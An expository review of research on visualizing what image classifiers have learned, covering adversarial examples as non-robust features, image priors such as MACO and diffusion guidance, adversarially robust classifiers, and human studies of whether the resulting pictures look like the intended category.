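Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny changes that flip a label often act on real evidence, not on meaningless quirks the network has picked up. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

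Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, including cats. The researchers chose a new category for each picture, altered the picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting labels look wrong, with cats labelled as deer, for example. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

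With random targets, the second network reached 63.3 percent accuracy, where chance is 10 percent. If the altered pictures had contained only quirks of the first network, the second should have done no better than chance. In a stricter version, every picture of a given category got the same wrong target, and the second network reached 43.7 percent. A network that learned from the visible shapes in this set would have called real cats deer and done worse than chance. Ordinary training gave 95.3 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 percent for random targets, 64.4 for fixed ones and 96.6 for ordinary training.

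The journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small alterations had added faint traces of visible features, and calculated that these could explain at least 23.5 points of the random version's 88 percent accuracy. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the fixed version, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set even when the pictures are unaltered, and saw the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that this fits their account. If a model labels green pictures as frogs, a network trained on its errors can still learn, correctly, that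 frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed the most important limit on the result. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard method. A new network trained on them also learned almost nothing about real photographs. When he repeated the stricter experiment, using one common way of limiting the size of the alterations, accuracy was 33.2 percent with standard alterations and 2.8 percent with his. So networks also have true quirks, and what a search finds depends on the search method. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

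A free search for the most cat-like image probably exploits both the quirks of a particular network and real patterns in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images for one ImageNet network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label about 64 percent of the time. Between networks with different designs, agreement fell to around 20 percent, still far above the one in a thousand expected from guessing. Some of what the search finds is therefore common to many networks and may reflect real patterns in photographs. This means an unrecognisable maximum doesn't prove that a classifier has learned nothing about cats. It may have learned something true about cat photographs that people can't see, which the search then exaggerated until nothing else was left.

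Researchers have not settled on one explanation. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another candidate, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its units than the units can keep apart. The classifiers in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, so the results don't show how the free search would turn out on a large vision model of 2026. Greater size alone is little reason to expect a recognisable cat, because a larger input gives the search even more pixel values to change. Better training data or a different training method might change the outcome, and repeating the same few steps on a newer model would show whether it does.

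## Keeping the search close to natural images

A free search over pixels usually ends in noise, so researchers who want a readable picture add an image prior, which is any constraint or model that keeps the search near images that look natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general form as

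maximise S(x) − λR(x)

where S is the score, R(x) is larger the less natural the picture x looks, and λ sets how much unnaturalness counts against it. The early penalty on large pixel values was a simple case. Nobody has an exact formula for naturalness, so R is always a stand-in.

The one-feature cats show how much depends on the setting. With equal spreads, the log-odds of "cat" were 2x and the average cat was at x = 1. Suppose we subtract a penalty of k(x − 1)²/2 for moving away from the average cat. The slope of the total is 2 − k(x − 1), which is zero at

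x = 1 + 2/k

With k = 1 the winner is at x = 3, where cats are about a seventh as common as they are at the average. With k = 10 the same classifier's winner is at x = 1.2, and almost nobody would notice anything odd about it. How ordinary the cat looks therefore depends on k, which the experimenter picks, often by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the nicest picture.

That penalty also helped the search by including the position of the average cat. A general penalty for unnaturalness would pull towards the average of all pictures, which is at x = 0 in this example. The winner would then be at 2/k, which is 0.2 when k = 10. The probability of a cat there is only about 60 percent, so a strong general penalty can produce a very natural picture that is hardly a cat.

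### Blurring, jitter and waves

The weakest restraints act on fine detail. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the picture slightly after every step. If pixels alternate between black and white, averaging each with its neighbour leaves plain grey, but a broad dark patch hardly changes. Blurring therefore removes whatever score the search gained from static, but it also removes edges, which real pictures need. Some experimenters use a filter that preserves sharp edges, or blur the gradient instead of the picture, so that fine detail can still build up if it keeps raising the score.

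With jitter, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the picture a little at random before each step, and the search raises the average score over many such versions. This favors shapes such as ears, which are still ears after a small shift, over static that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place and loses its advantage after a shift of one pixel.

In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined jitter with a change of coordinates, and their method became standard. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from slow ones that stretch across the whole picture to fast ones that change from pixel to pixel. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, with a weighting that lets the slow waves grow more quickly. This changes where a search of a few hundred steps is likely to stop, although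 the highest-scoring picture stays the same because the waves can still form any picture.

Olah's team used at least a dozen kinds of random transformation on VGG, a classifier from 2014. According to Fel and colleagues, the method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations one adds, because fast waves eventually appear in the picture anyway. They propose a stricter rule, MACO, which fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. They left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Unlike the change of coordinates, this rule removes pictures from the search space, such as pure static, which needs stronger fast waves than the rule permits. MACO also crops the picture at random and adds noise during the search.

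Fel and colleagues then removed the restraints, using a classifier called FlexiViT. The distances below show how far each picture is from real photographs of its category in the network's intermediate layers.

| Search | Logit reached | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 617.9 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 680.1 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707.3 |
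| Fourier with transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 |
| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 |

Removing each restraint raised the logit and made the picture look less like a photograph. The classifier therefore scores the less natural pictures highest, and it would be wrong to present a more natural-looking one as its most cat-like image without naming the restraints used. Still, MACO with crops and noise beats the fully restrained Fourier search on both measures, so a well-chosen restraint can lower the logit less and give a more natural picture.

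MACO's pictures also depend less on one network's quirks. Six other classifiers gave MACO's FlexiViT pictures the intended label 64 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 61 percent for the Fourier pictures.

### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build a picture out of many layers, ranging from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224. The computer enlarges every layer to full size, adds them together and squeezes the sum into the legal range:

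x = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄)

Here P₁ is the enlarged one-pixel layer and P₂₂₄ is the finest layer. The search changes all the layers at once. The slope for a pixel in a coarse layer is the sum of the slopes for all the full-size pixels it covers, so it is large when those slopes have the same sign and small when they nearly cancel. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than static. The finest layer could still produce almost any picture, so the restraint, as with the Fourier method, depends on which images the search reaches in a limited number of steps, here 100.

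The score came from CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, and the search looks for a picture whose list points in nearly the same direction as the caption's. Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and the combined scores of three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene. Using the layers as well produced recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags.

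These results bear on a claim made in the 2022 argument about faces by the participant who defended generators, that a network trained to judge images learns only the boundaries between categories, which is too little information to draw good images. Fort and Whitaker used no trained generator, and nothing in their layers and shifts is specific to volcanoes, so the volcano's shape must have come from CLIP. However, CLIP learned from captions, which carry more information than category labels, so an ordinary cat classifier may have learned less. Fort and Whitaker also judged the pictures by eye, without a study of human viewers. They report that quality varied between runs and that some CLIP models made poor generators for no obvious reason.

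They also had to adjust the score. To keep the caption's words from appearing in the picture, they subtracted some of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Without such a correction, a picture containing the written word "cat" might outscore a plain picture of a cat. They also subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure" to prevent several images from piling up in one frame, a problem that may be related to the three-faced cats a forum user remembered.

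Other researchers have since adopted the method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), because unrestrained searches can exploit the quirks of one model and produce images that transfer poorly to others. The same idea can also be built into the classifier being tested, so that the experimenter does not have to add the restraint to the search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built such a classifier in 2024 by combining several resolutions, and Fort and Whitaker mention early signs that attacks on it often make changes people can interpret.

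### Searching with a trained generator

Stronger restraints learn from pictures what pictures look like. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues, who had earlier made the fooling images, searched inside a pretrained generator G. The search adjusts the generator's input z instead of the pixels, so the problem becomes

maximise S(G(z))

over all permitted z. The search can find only pictures that the generator is able to draw. In 2017 they added a learned estimate of which inputs are likely, which also pulls the search away from odd corners of the generator's range.

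Diffusion models permit a similar search. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe it, classifier guidance combines the diffusion model's estimate with the gradient of a separately trained classifier. The diffusion model estimates which change would make a noisy picture more probable, and the classifier supplies the change that would make it more probably a cat. In simplified form, each step follows

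∇ log p(x) + s ∇ log P(cat | x)

and the experimenter sets the scale s. At s = 1, Bayes' rule makes this the slope of log p(x | cat), so the ideal result is a normal sample of cats. A larger s favours pictures that the classifier finds easier to tell from non-cats. In the one-feature example, s = 5 moves the most common result from x = 1 to about 1.4. The effect can be uneven in practice. When the researchers behind *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all.

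Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason for preferring this kind of restraint. They consider the collection of pictures that reaches a given average score while departing as little as possible from natural images. The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best collection weights each natural picture x by exp(βS(x)), where S(x) is the picture's score, and a higher target average requires a larger β.

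They tried this on internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model, using a diffusion model as the source of natural images. Even with this strong prior, raising one feature's average activation moved the images further from the diffusion model's normal output. At average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, the distance was 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7, while two sets of normal output differed by only 0.32.

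The subject of a picture can change as its score rises. For one feature, moderately scoring pictures showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At higher scores, a tennis ball dominated and the court mattered less. A person who saw only the highest-scoring pictures might conclude that the feature detects balls. Similarly, a classifier's most cat-like picture could mainly show one part of what the classifier uses to recognise cats.

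Images made with learned priors tend to look better. Zhou and colleagues showed four people sets of four pictures and asked them to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set shared a concept. Their method averaged about 2.9 and MACO about 2.0. But the raters disagreed a great deal. One gave the two methods average scores of 2.90 and 2.77, and another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

### Did the classifier draw the cat?

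A learned prior can change what people see even when the network under test stays the same. In work on handwritten digits, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that earlier methods often produced images people could not recognise, so people's answers were close to random. Using a diffusion model trained on digits as the prior made the images look natural.

A learned generator makes a pass hard to interpret. If a generator could draw only cats, lorries and teacups, and a classifier had learned nothing about cats except pointed ears, the search would still return a cat that people recognised at once. But the classifier would have determined only which of the three subjects appeared, while the generator supplied the whiskers, the fur and the number of eyes. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors because no one can separate the two contributions by looking at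 the picture.

Three controls would help.

1. Replace the classifier with an untrained copy, which has the same design but random weights. If the search still produces cats about as often, the prior is responsible.
2. Keep the trained classifier but search for "lorry", or for something closer such as "fox". People who don't know the target should now see lorries or foxes. If they often see cats, the classifier is not controlling the subject.
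3. Use a prior that has never seen a cat. Any specifically cat-like shape then has to come from the classifier, or from similar animals in the prior's training pictures.

Suppose people call 90 percent of the pictures cats in the main experiment, 4 percent with the untrained classifier and 1 percent when the target is "lorry". The classifier clearly determined the subject. But the imaginary classifier that detected only ears would do just as well, so the first two controls can't show where the details came from. Only the third addresses that. Pictures of foxes, lynxes and small dogs would still expose the model to nearly every part of a cat, so the experimenter should repeat the test with those animals removed from the training data as well.

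Blurring, jitter and layers of different resolution pass the third control automatically, because they contain no information about any animal. The only image information in MACO is average wave strengths. We would therefore learn more about the classifier from a recognisable cat made with one of these methods than from a much prettier cat made with a diffusion model.

### A diffusion model that has never seen a face

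An experiment like the third control could show whether a diffusion model trained on everything except faces would draw faces badly even with a classifier's guidance, as predicted in 2022. No one seems to have published exactly this test, but several experiments have been similar.

*GUIDE* (2024) has the most similar design. It trained a diffusion model on only two kinds of fish, goldfish and tiger sharks, then used a classifier to guide the model towards categories missing from its training images, with the classifier scale set to 10. The study was about how a network can learn new categories without forgetting old ones, and it presents the pictures as grids of random samples. Its prior is also far narrower than the one in the prediction, where the model would be trained on everything but faces and so would still learn what skin, hair, hands and animals' eyes look like.

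*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that a classifier can steer an image generator toward categories the generator has never seen. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3 to make 400 pictures for each of several categories that, according to the paper, the older Stable Diffusion 2 had never seen. They trained a classifier on these pictures and used it to steer the older generator. Without steering, the older generator's pictures differed greatly from the training pictures, but steering made them closely resemble those pictures. However, one prompt asked for a fashion model with virtual-reality gear on a digital runway. The older generator had presumably seen people, headsets and runways, so that category is a new combination of familiar things. A face would be harder for a generator that had never seen one, because it would lack both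 the parts and their arrangement.

The search also depends on whether the image model can represent unfamiliar objects. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) found that diffusion models trained on a single kind of image could reconstruct arbitrary pictures from noise found by running each picture backwards through the model. From a few examples of an unfamiliar kind of image, the researchers could then produce new ones without retraining the model or using a classifier. A model trained without faces may therefore have inputs that produce them, and the difficulty would be finding those inputs using only a classifier's gradient.

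Models trained only on faces have had the opposite problem. In *Transflow Learning* (2019), an older type of generator gave interesting results for cartoon and painted faces, but often nonsense for images that nobody could interpret as a face. Zhou and colleagues replaced their general diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 face photographs and used it to visualise the same DINOv3 features. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, but neither measures whether people can recognise the subject.

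The prediction remains plausible but unproven. A fair test would train two diffusion models on equally large image collections, one with faces and one without, guide both with the same classifier at several scales, and ask people to rate the results without knowing which model made them. If the model trained without faces produced good ones, that would refute the prediction and show that the classifier had learned the layout of a face. Bad faces would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might not have learned the layout, or the diffusion model's prior might be suppressing it.

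### What the pictures tell people about a classifier

Researchers mostly make these pictures to explain networks, so they have tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. That is a different question from whether a picture looks like a cat, but the answer affects how much we can conclude when one does.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a unit in the middle of a network, along with pictures that activated it weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. They were right 82 percent of the time after seeing synthetic pictures made by Olah's method and 92 percent after seeing real photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. When they saw only one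 strongly activating picture and no weakly activating ones, they were right 65 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 73 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

Synthetic pictures helped people only a little on a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People got 68 percent right with synthetic pictures as examples, 66 to 67 percent with alternatives such as real photographs, and 60 percent with no examples.

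Newer methods have done somewhat better. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a similar covering task, this time about category scores. MACO's pictures helped significantly more than Olah's, which were not significantly better than having no pictures. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its pictures did better than those from earlier methods in a study with 58 volunteers. Such studies are difficult to compare, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still judges its pictures by eye because researchers have no accepted measure of how well people can interpret them.

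Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the first task with a model of image similarity. The similarity model's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human results across the vision models that people had already assessed. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that better classifiers tended to have units that were harder to interpret. But their main results used real photographs as the examples, so they don't show that a better classifier's most cat-like image looks less like a cat.

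Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a more basic problem. They fed a well-known classifier the synthetic pictures that Olah's method had made for its output categories. If the "cat" picture captured how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category, the synthetic pictures scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So the network processes the synthetic cat picture differently from a cat photograph through most of its layers, even though it gives the picture a high cat score.

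Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that produced misleading pictures. They added a small detector that told photographs from synthetic images with 99.5 percent accuracy. The "feather" output still responded to feathers in photographs, but in synthetic images it responded to doughnuts, so a search for the most feather-like picture produced a doughnut. They could also make the search produce the Mona Lisa. With every output altered in this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

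A theorem in the same work shows that the problem arises even without such a detector, which nobody would expect ordinary training to produce. Suppose we know which pictures get the highest and lowest scores, and what those scores are. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the scores of other pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two. The one-feature classifier with a score of 2x is among the few exceptions, because its scores lie on a straight line and the two ends determine everything between them. A real classifier could have a perfect-looking cat at its maximum and still give ordinary photographs senseless scores, or have a monstrous one there and still label nearly all of them correctly.

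## Choosing the classifier

The searches that ended in noise used ordinary classifiers, and the remedies so far have all changed the search. Another remedy is to change the classifier. The best-known way is adversarial training, which produces a robust classifier. Plain gradient ascent on one, with no blurring, jitter or generator, can turn a coarse smear of colour into something that looks like an animal.

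### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty on labelled photographs. Adversarial training lowers the average penalty after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each photograph:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a photograph, y for its label, L for the penalty, δ for the change and ε for the change's maximum size.

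Finding the maximum inside the brackets requires an inner search. With the weights fixed, the computer changes the photograph slightly in the direction that raises the penalty, pulls it back if it is more than ε from the original, and repeats. In the outer step, the computer adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered photograph its original label. For example, if the inner search has altered a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it a dog, the computer trains the network to label the altered photograph a cat.

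In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took seven inner steps for each weight update, so training needed about eight times as many gradient calculations as usual. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, and set ε to 3 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a change of size 3 shifts each value by 0.0077, or about 2/255, the same unnoticeable shift used in the earlier linear example.

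That example also helps explain why the training changes where a search ends. Suppose one pixel's value averages η in pictures of cats and −η in other pictures, where η is small. A positive weight w on that pixel adds wη to a typical cat's score, but the adversary can subtract wε. When ε is larger than η, the adversary can subtract more than the weight adds, so training pushes the weight to zero.

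A later search then can't use that value to raise the score. It can use only features with a stronger link to the label, and people are more likely to notice those. This should exclude many of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Faint patterns can be good evidence when there are many of them, so a classifier that ignores them may make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this must happen in an artificial task. In that task, one strong feature, with a value of 1 or −1, matches the label 95 percent of the time. Each of many weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for one label and −η for the other.

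With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is nearly useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87 percent of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the sign is then right only 0.13 percent of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which is still right 95 percent of the time.

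Tsipras and colleagues showed that, in this task, any classifier that is right at least 99 percent of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the task itself creates the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy.

People seem to recognise cats accurately and robustly, so real photographs may contain better features than this task does. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle features that people ignore. They added that classifiers trained in the ordinary way may rely on brittle features even where better ones exist.

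On CIFAR-10, networks trained against larger changes were less accurate on unaltered pictures. An ordinary network classified 92.2 percent of these pictures correctly.

| Largest change (ε) | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Ordinary network, under attack | Robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 91.8% | 45.6% | 84.7% |
| 0.31 | 88.4% | 8.8% | 68.7% |
| 1.25 | 75.8% | 3.3% | 39.8% |

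The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where the robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used to make pictures was only 45 percent accurate. Later robust networks are much more accurate. The four that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had accuracies from 71.0 to 79.7 percent. *MAGIC* (2022) makes images with a network trained against only very small changes, which keeps the network's accuracy high. An accurate classifier can therefore produce readable pictures.

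### Pictures made with a robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues first drew the gradient as a map of how strongly each pixel affects the penalty. The map looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks it followed edges and other visible parts of the object, even though the researchers had only scaled and clipped the values for display.

They then followed the gradient much further, changing a test photograph to raise the penalty for its correct label without choosing a new label to aim for. The result looked like a noisy copy of the photograph when they used an ordinary network, but often looked like a member of another category when they used a robust one.

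Santurkar and colleagues generated images for chosen categories. For each category, they shrank the training photographs to a quarter of their width and height and fitted a many-dimensional bell curve to them, which describes the average picture and how the pixel values vary together. They started with a random draw from this curve, a coarse image with roughly the category's colours and layout. They then adjusted the image in 60 steps to raise the classifier's score for the category. They displayed randomly selected results rather than the best ones.

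They scored the pictures in two ways. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of the pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures got an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. The classifier's pictures did far worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet distance, scoring 36.0 compared with 7.4.

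Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise other classifiers' confidence too. The Inception Score rewards that confidence. The pictures were made to maximise one classifier's score and then did well on a test scored by another classifier, which is weak evidence about what people would see. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN also had a higher Inception Score, 9.2 against 7.5. No human judges took part, so the claim that the pictures look realistic rests on the researchers' own view and the printed samples.

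One of their failures is especially useful for the perfect-cat test. They trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, with a separate limit on the change to each pixel value, and used it to turn zebras into horses. The results were implausible, apparently because the network had linked "horse" with blue sky. Robust training had made it ignore faint patterns, but not obvious ones like the colour of the sky. A robust classifier's concept can therefore be easy to see and still wrong, though in this case the search exposed the error.

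A robust classifier can also improve a search that has a strong prior. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary and a robust classifier as guides for a diffusion model, using the same random start and label, and reports better images with the robust one.

### Why the gradients look natural

Most small changes to a photograph only add static, but some produce another natural picture, such as one with slightly longer ears. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) treat natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. The gradient at any photograph then splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it.

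Suppose 1,000 of the 150,528 independent directions in which a picture can change are natural. If a classifier were equally sensitive in all of the 150,528 directions, more than 99 percent of the squared length of its gradient would point off the surface of natural pictures. The gradient would look like static when displayed as an image, even if the small remaining part traced a cat perfectly.

For very small changes, the theory is short. A change u alters the score by about ∇S · u. If u is random noise with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared effect is σ²‖∇S‖². If the noise has only its off-surface part, the average is σ²‖∇S_off‖², where ∇S_off is the off-surface part of the gradient. Dividing the second by the first gives

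off-surface share of the sensitivity = ‖∇S_off‖² / ‖∇S‖²

So if a classifier hardly responds to unnatural changes, its gradient must point almost entirely along natural ones.

It is less obvious why adversarial training should have this effect, since it discourages sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the labels are the reason. To label photographs correctly, a network has to respond to some changes along the surface, such as those that turn a cat into a dog. No photographs lie off the surface, so the network can become insensitive to changes that lead off it without losing accuracy.

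Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They trained networks with three methods for increasing robustness, at many strengths. The least robust networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As training got stronger, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about level. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

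Srinivas and colleagues also compared each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the change that would make the picture more probable. The resemblance was greatest at a middle strength of robust training and then declined, so more robustness is not always better. They assessed the resemblance with a network-based measure of visual similarity, not with human judgments. They also say they have no rigorous proof that robust training must reduce off-surface sensitivity.

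Another of their theorems is that a perfect classifier's gradient affects only the parts of a picture that help to tell the categories apart. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the gradient doesn't change the background. But following a natural-looking direction can still lead to an unnatural-looking maximum, as it did with the one-feature cats, whose ears became more and more pointed.

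### How far the searches went

The theorem applies to tiny changes to photographs, and the training covers changes up to ε. The searches allowed much larger changes, though most still had a limit.

| Search with a robust classifier | Starting picture | Limit in training | Limit in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, away from the correct label | Photograph | 1 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, generating images | Coarse patch fitted to the category | 3 | 40, in 60 steps |
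| Santurkar and colleagues, turning one category into another | Photograph | 3 | 60, in 80 steps |
| Santurkar and colleagues, towards several categories in turn | Photograph | 3.5 | 300, in 500 steps |

For a 224 by 224 picture, the distance from plain grey to a picture with every value at 0 or 1 is 194. A limit of 40 is about a fifth of that. The result is the best picture the search found within that limit of its starting point, and pictures further away may score much higher.

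The starting picture also matters. A coarse patch fitted to cat photographs already contains cats' usual colours and position in the frame. A 60-step search may keep much of that layout and work mostly on fur and eyes. If the result has one head in a sensible position, that may be only partly due to the classifier.

The search with a limit of 300 comes closest to the original proposal. If the values in a photograph lie about 0.25 from mid-grey, even the most distant picture with valid pixel values is only about 300 away, so the limit excluded almost nothing. The network sorted pictures into nine broad groups of animals, including cats. Santurkar and colleagues report that the resulting pictures resembled their target categories.

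That is evidence for a pass, because a similarly unconstrained search on an ordinary network tends to produce noise. But the search raised the probability rather than the logit, and Santurkar and colleagues do not report whether the score had stopped rising after 500 steps. A longer search on the logit could still have added a second head.

### From networks to people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's classification also alter the category people see. They used robust networks to find small changes to photographs, some meant to disrupt the category people saw and others to replace it with a particular new one.

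Both kinds of change strongly disrupted how people categorized the pictures or shifted them to the intended category, even though researchers had presumed human perception to be stable under changes of that size. The "wormholes" of the title are these short routes from one human category to another. Such pictures are not adversarial examples by the definition used for ordinary networks, because people see the change of category too.

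This is the best evidence that a robust network's gradient points in a direction that matters to people, because it relies on people's responses instead of a researcher's impression of a picture. But the changes were deliberately small and began from photographs, so the altered pictures stayed close to natural ones, whereas the perfect-cat test goes to the opposite extreme. One small step along the gradient could make a dog look more cat-like to people even if a thousand such steps led to an image they wouldn't recognize as a cat.

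Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023) made images that produce the same response in a network as a given photograph, and tested whether people could recognise them. People often could not, though they did better with images made from robust networks.

This result suggests that there may be no single most cat-like image. If two pictures produce the same activity in one layer of a network, every later layer responds to them identically, and they get the same cat score. An unrecognisable image could have exactly the same maximum score as a perfect-looking cat. An experimenter who ran the search once might find either, which is a good reason to run it from many starting points and show people every result.

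A classifier can also agree with people in one experiment and disagree with them in another. Reznik and colleagues found large disagreements between people and robust classifiers on images designed to make the classifiers disagree with each other.

### Classifiers that also model the pictures

An ordinary classifier learns nothing about how common a picture is, and its labels leave the amount shared by all its logits undetermined. A joint energy model uses that spare amount, by treating the logits as a description of pictures and labels together:

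log p(x, cat) = S(x) − log Z

Here S is the cat logit and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one over all pictures and labels. Nobody can calculate Z, but it is the same for every picture, so we can compare pictures without it.

The earlier picture has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. A second picture with logits of 15, 13 and 11 has the same probability of being a cat, but in a joint energy model it is about 22,000 times as common as the first.

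This changes what a search for the highest cat logit would find. The logit now ranks pictures by p(x, cat), which gives the same order as p(x | cat), so the search would find the peak of the density of cat pictures rather than the picture least likely to be anything else. With the one-feature cats, that would be the average cat, at x = 1. With real images, the result might be disappointing in a different way, because the images Karczewski and colleagues found near density peaks were often blank, blurred or cartoon-like.

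The training also resembles the search. It uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly changes a picture to raise the probability density the model currently gives it, adding a little random noise at each step. The computer then adjusts the model to raise the density of real photographs and lower the density of these samples. If the model gives a patch of static a high density by mistake, the static is likely to turn up among the samples and have its density lowered. When Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images, they ran one round of evolution for each new network, whereas a joint energy model is trained on new samples at every adjustment of its weights.

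Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied how much of the training went into modelling pictures. Their objective was, with an adjustment to put the two terms on a comparable scale,

α × log p(x) + (1 − α) × log P(y | x)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary classifier training, and at α = 1 the network models the pictures and ignores their labels. The researchers trained networks of the same design at eleven values of α from 0 to 1 and compared them with people on six kinds of judgement.

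The best match to people was always in between. It was at about 0.3 for the parts of a photograph that people find most useful in recognising an object, and at 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface is. It was at about 0.6 for judging which of two distorted patches looks more like the original, and at 0.8 for the spread of labels that people give to ambiguous photographs.

Values of α near the middle also did best on the other two tests. One compared the network's errors on degraded photographs with people's. The other used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, which people classify by shape about 96 percent of the time. The best mixed networks chose the shape nearly 70 percent of the time, well above two standard classifiers. The preference for shape kept rising with α, so the middle setting came out best only because the comparison also counted accuracy.

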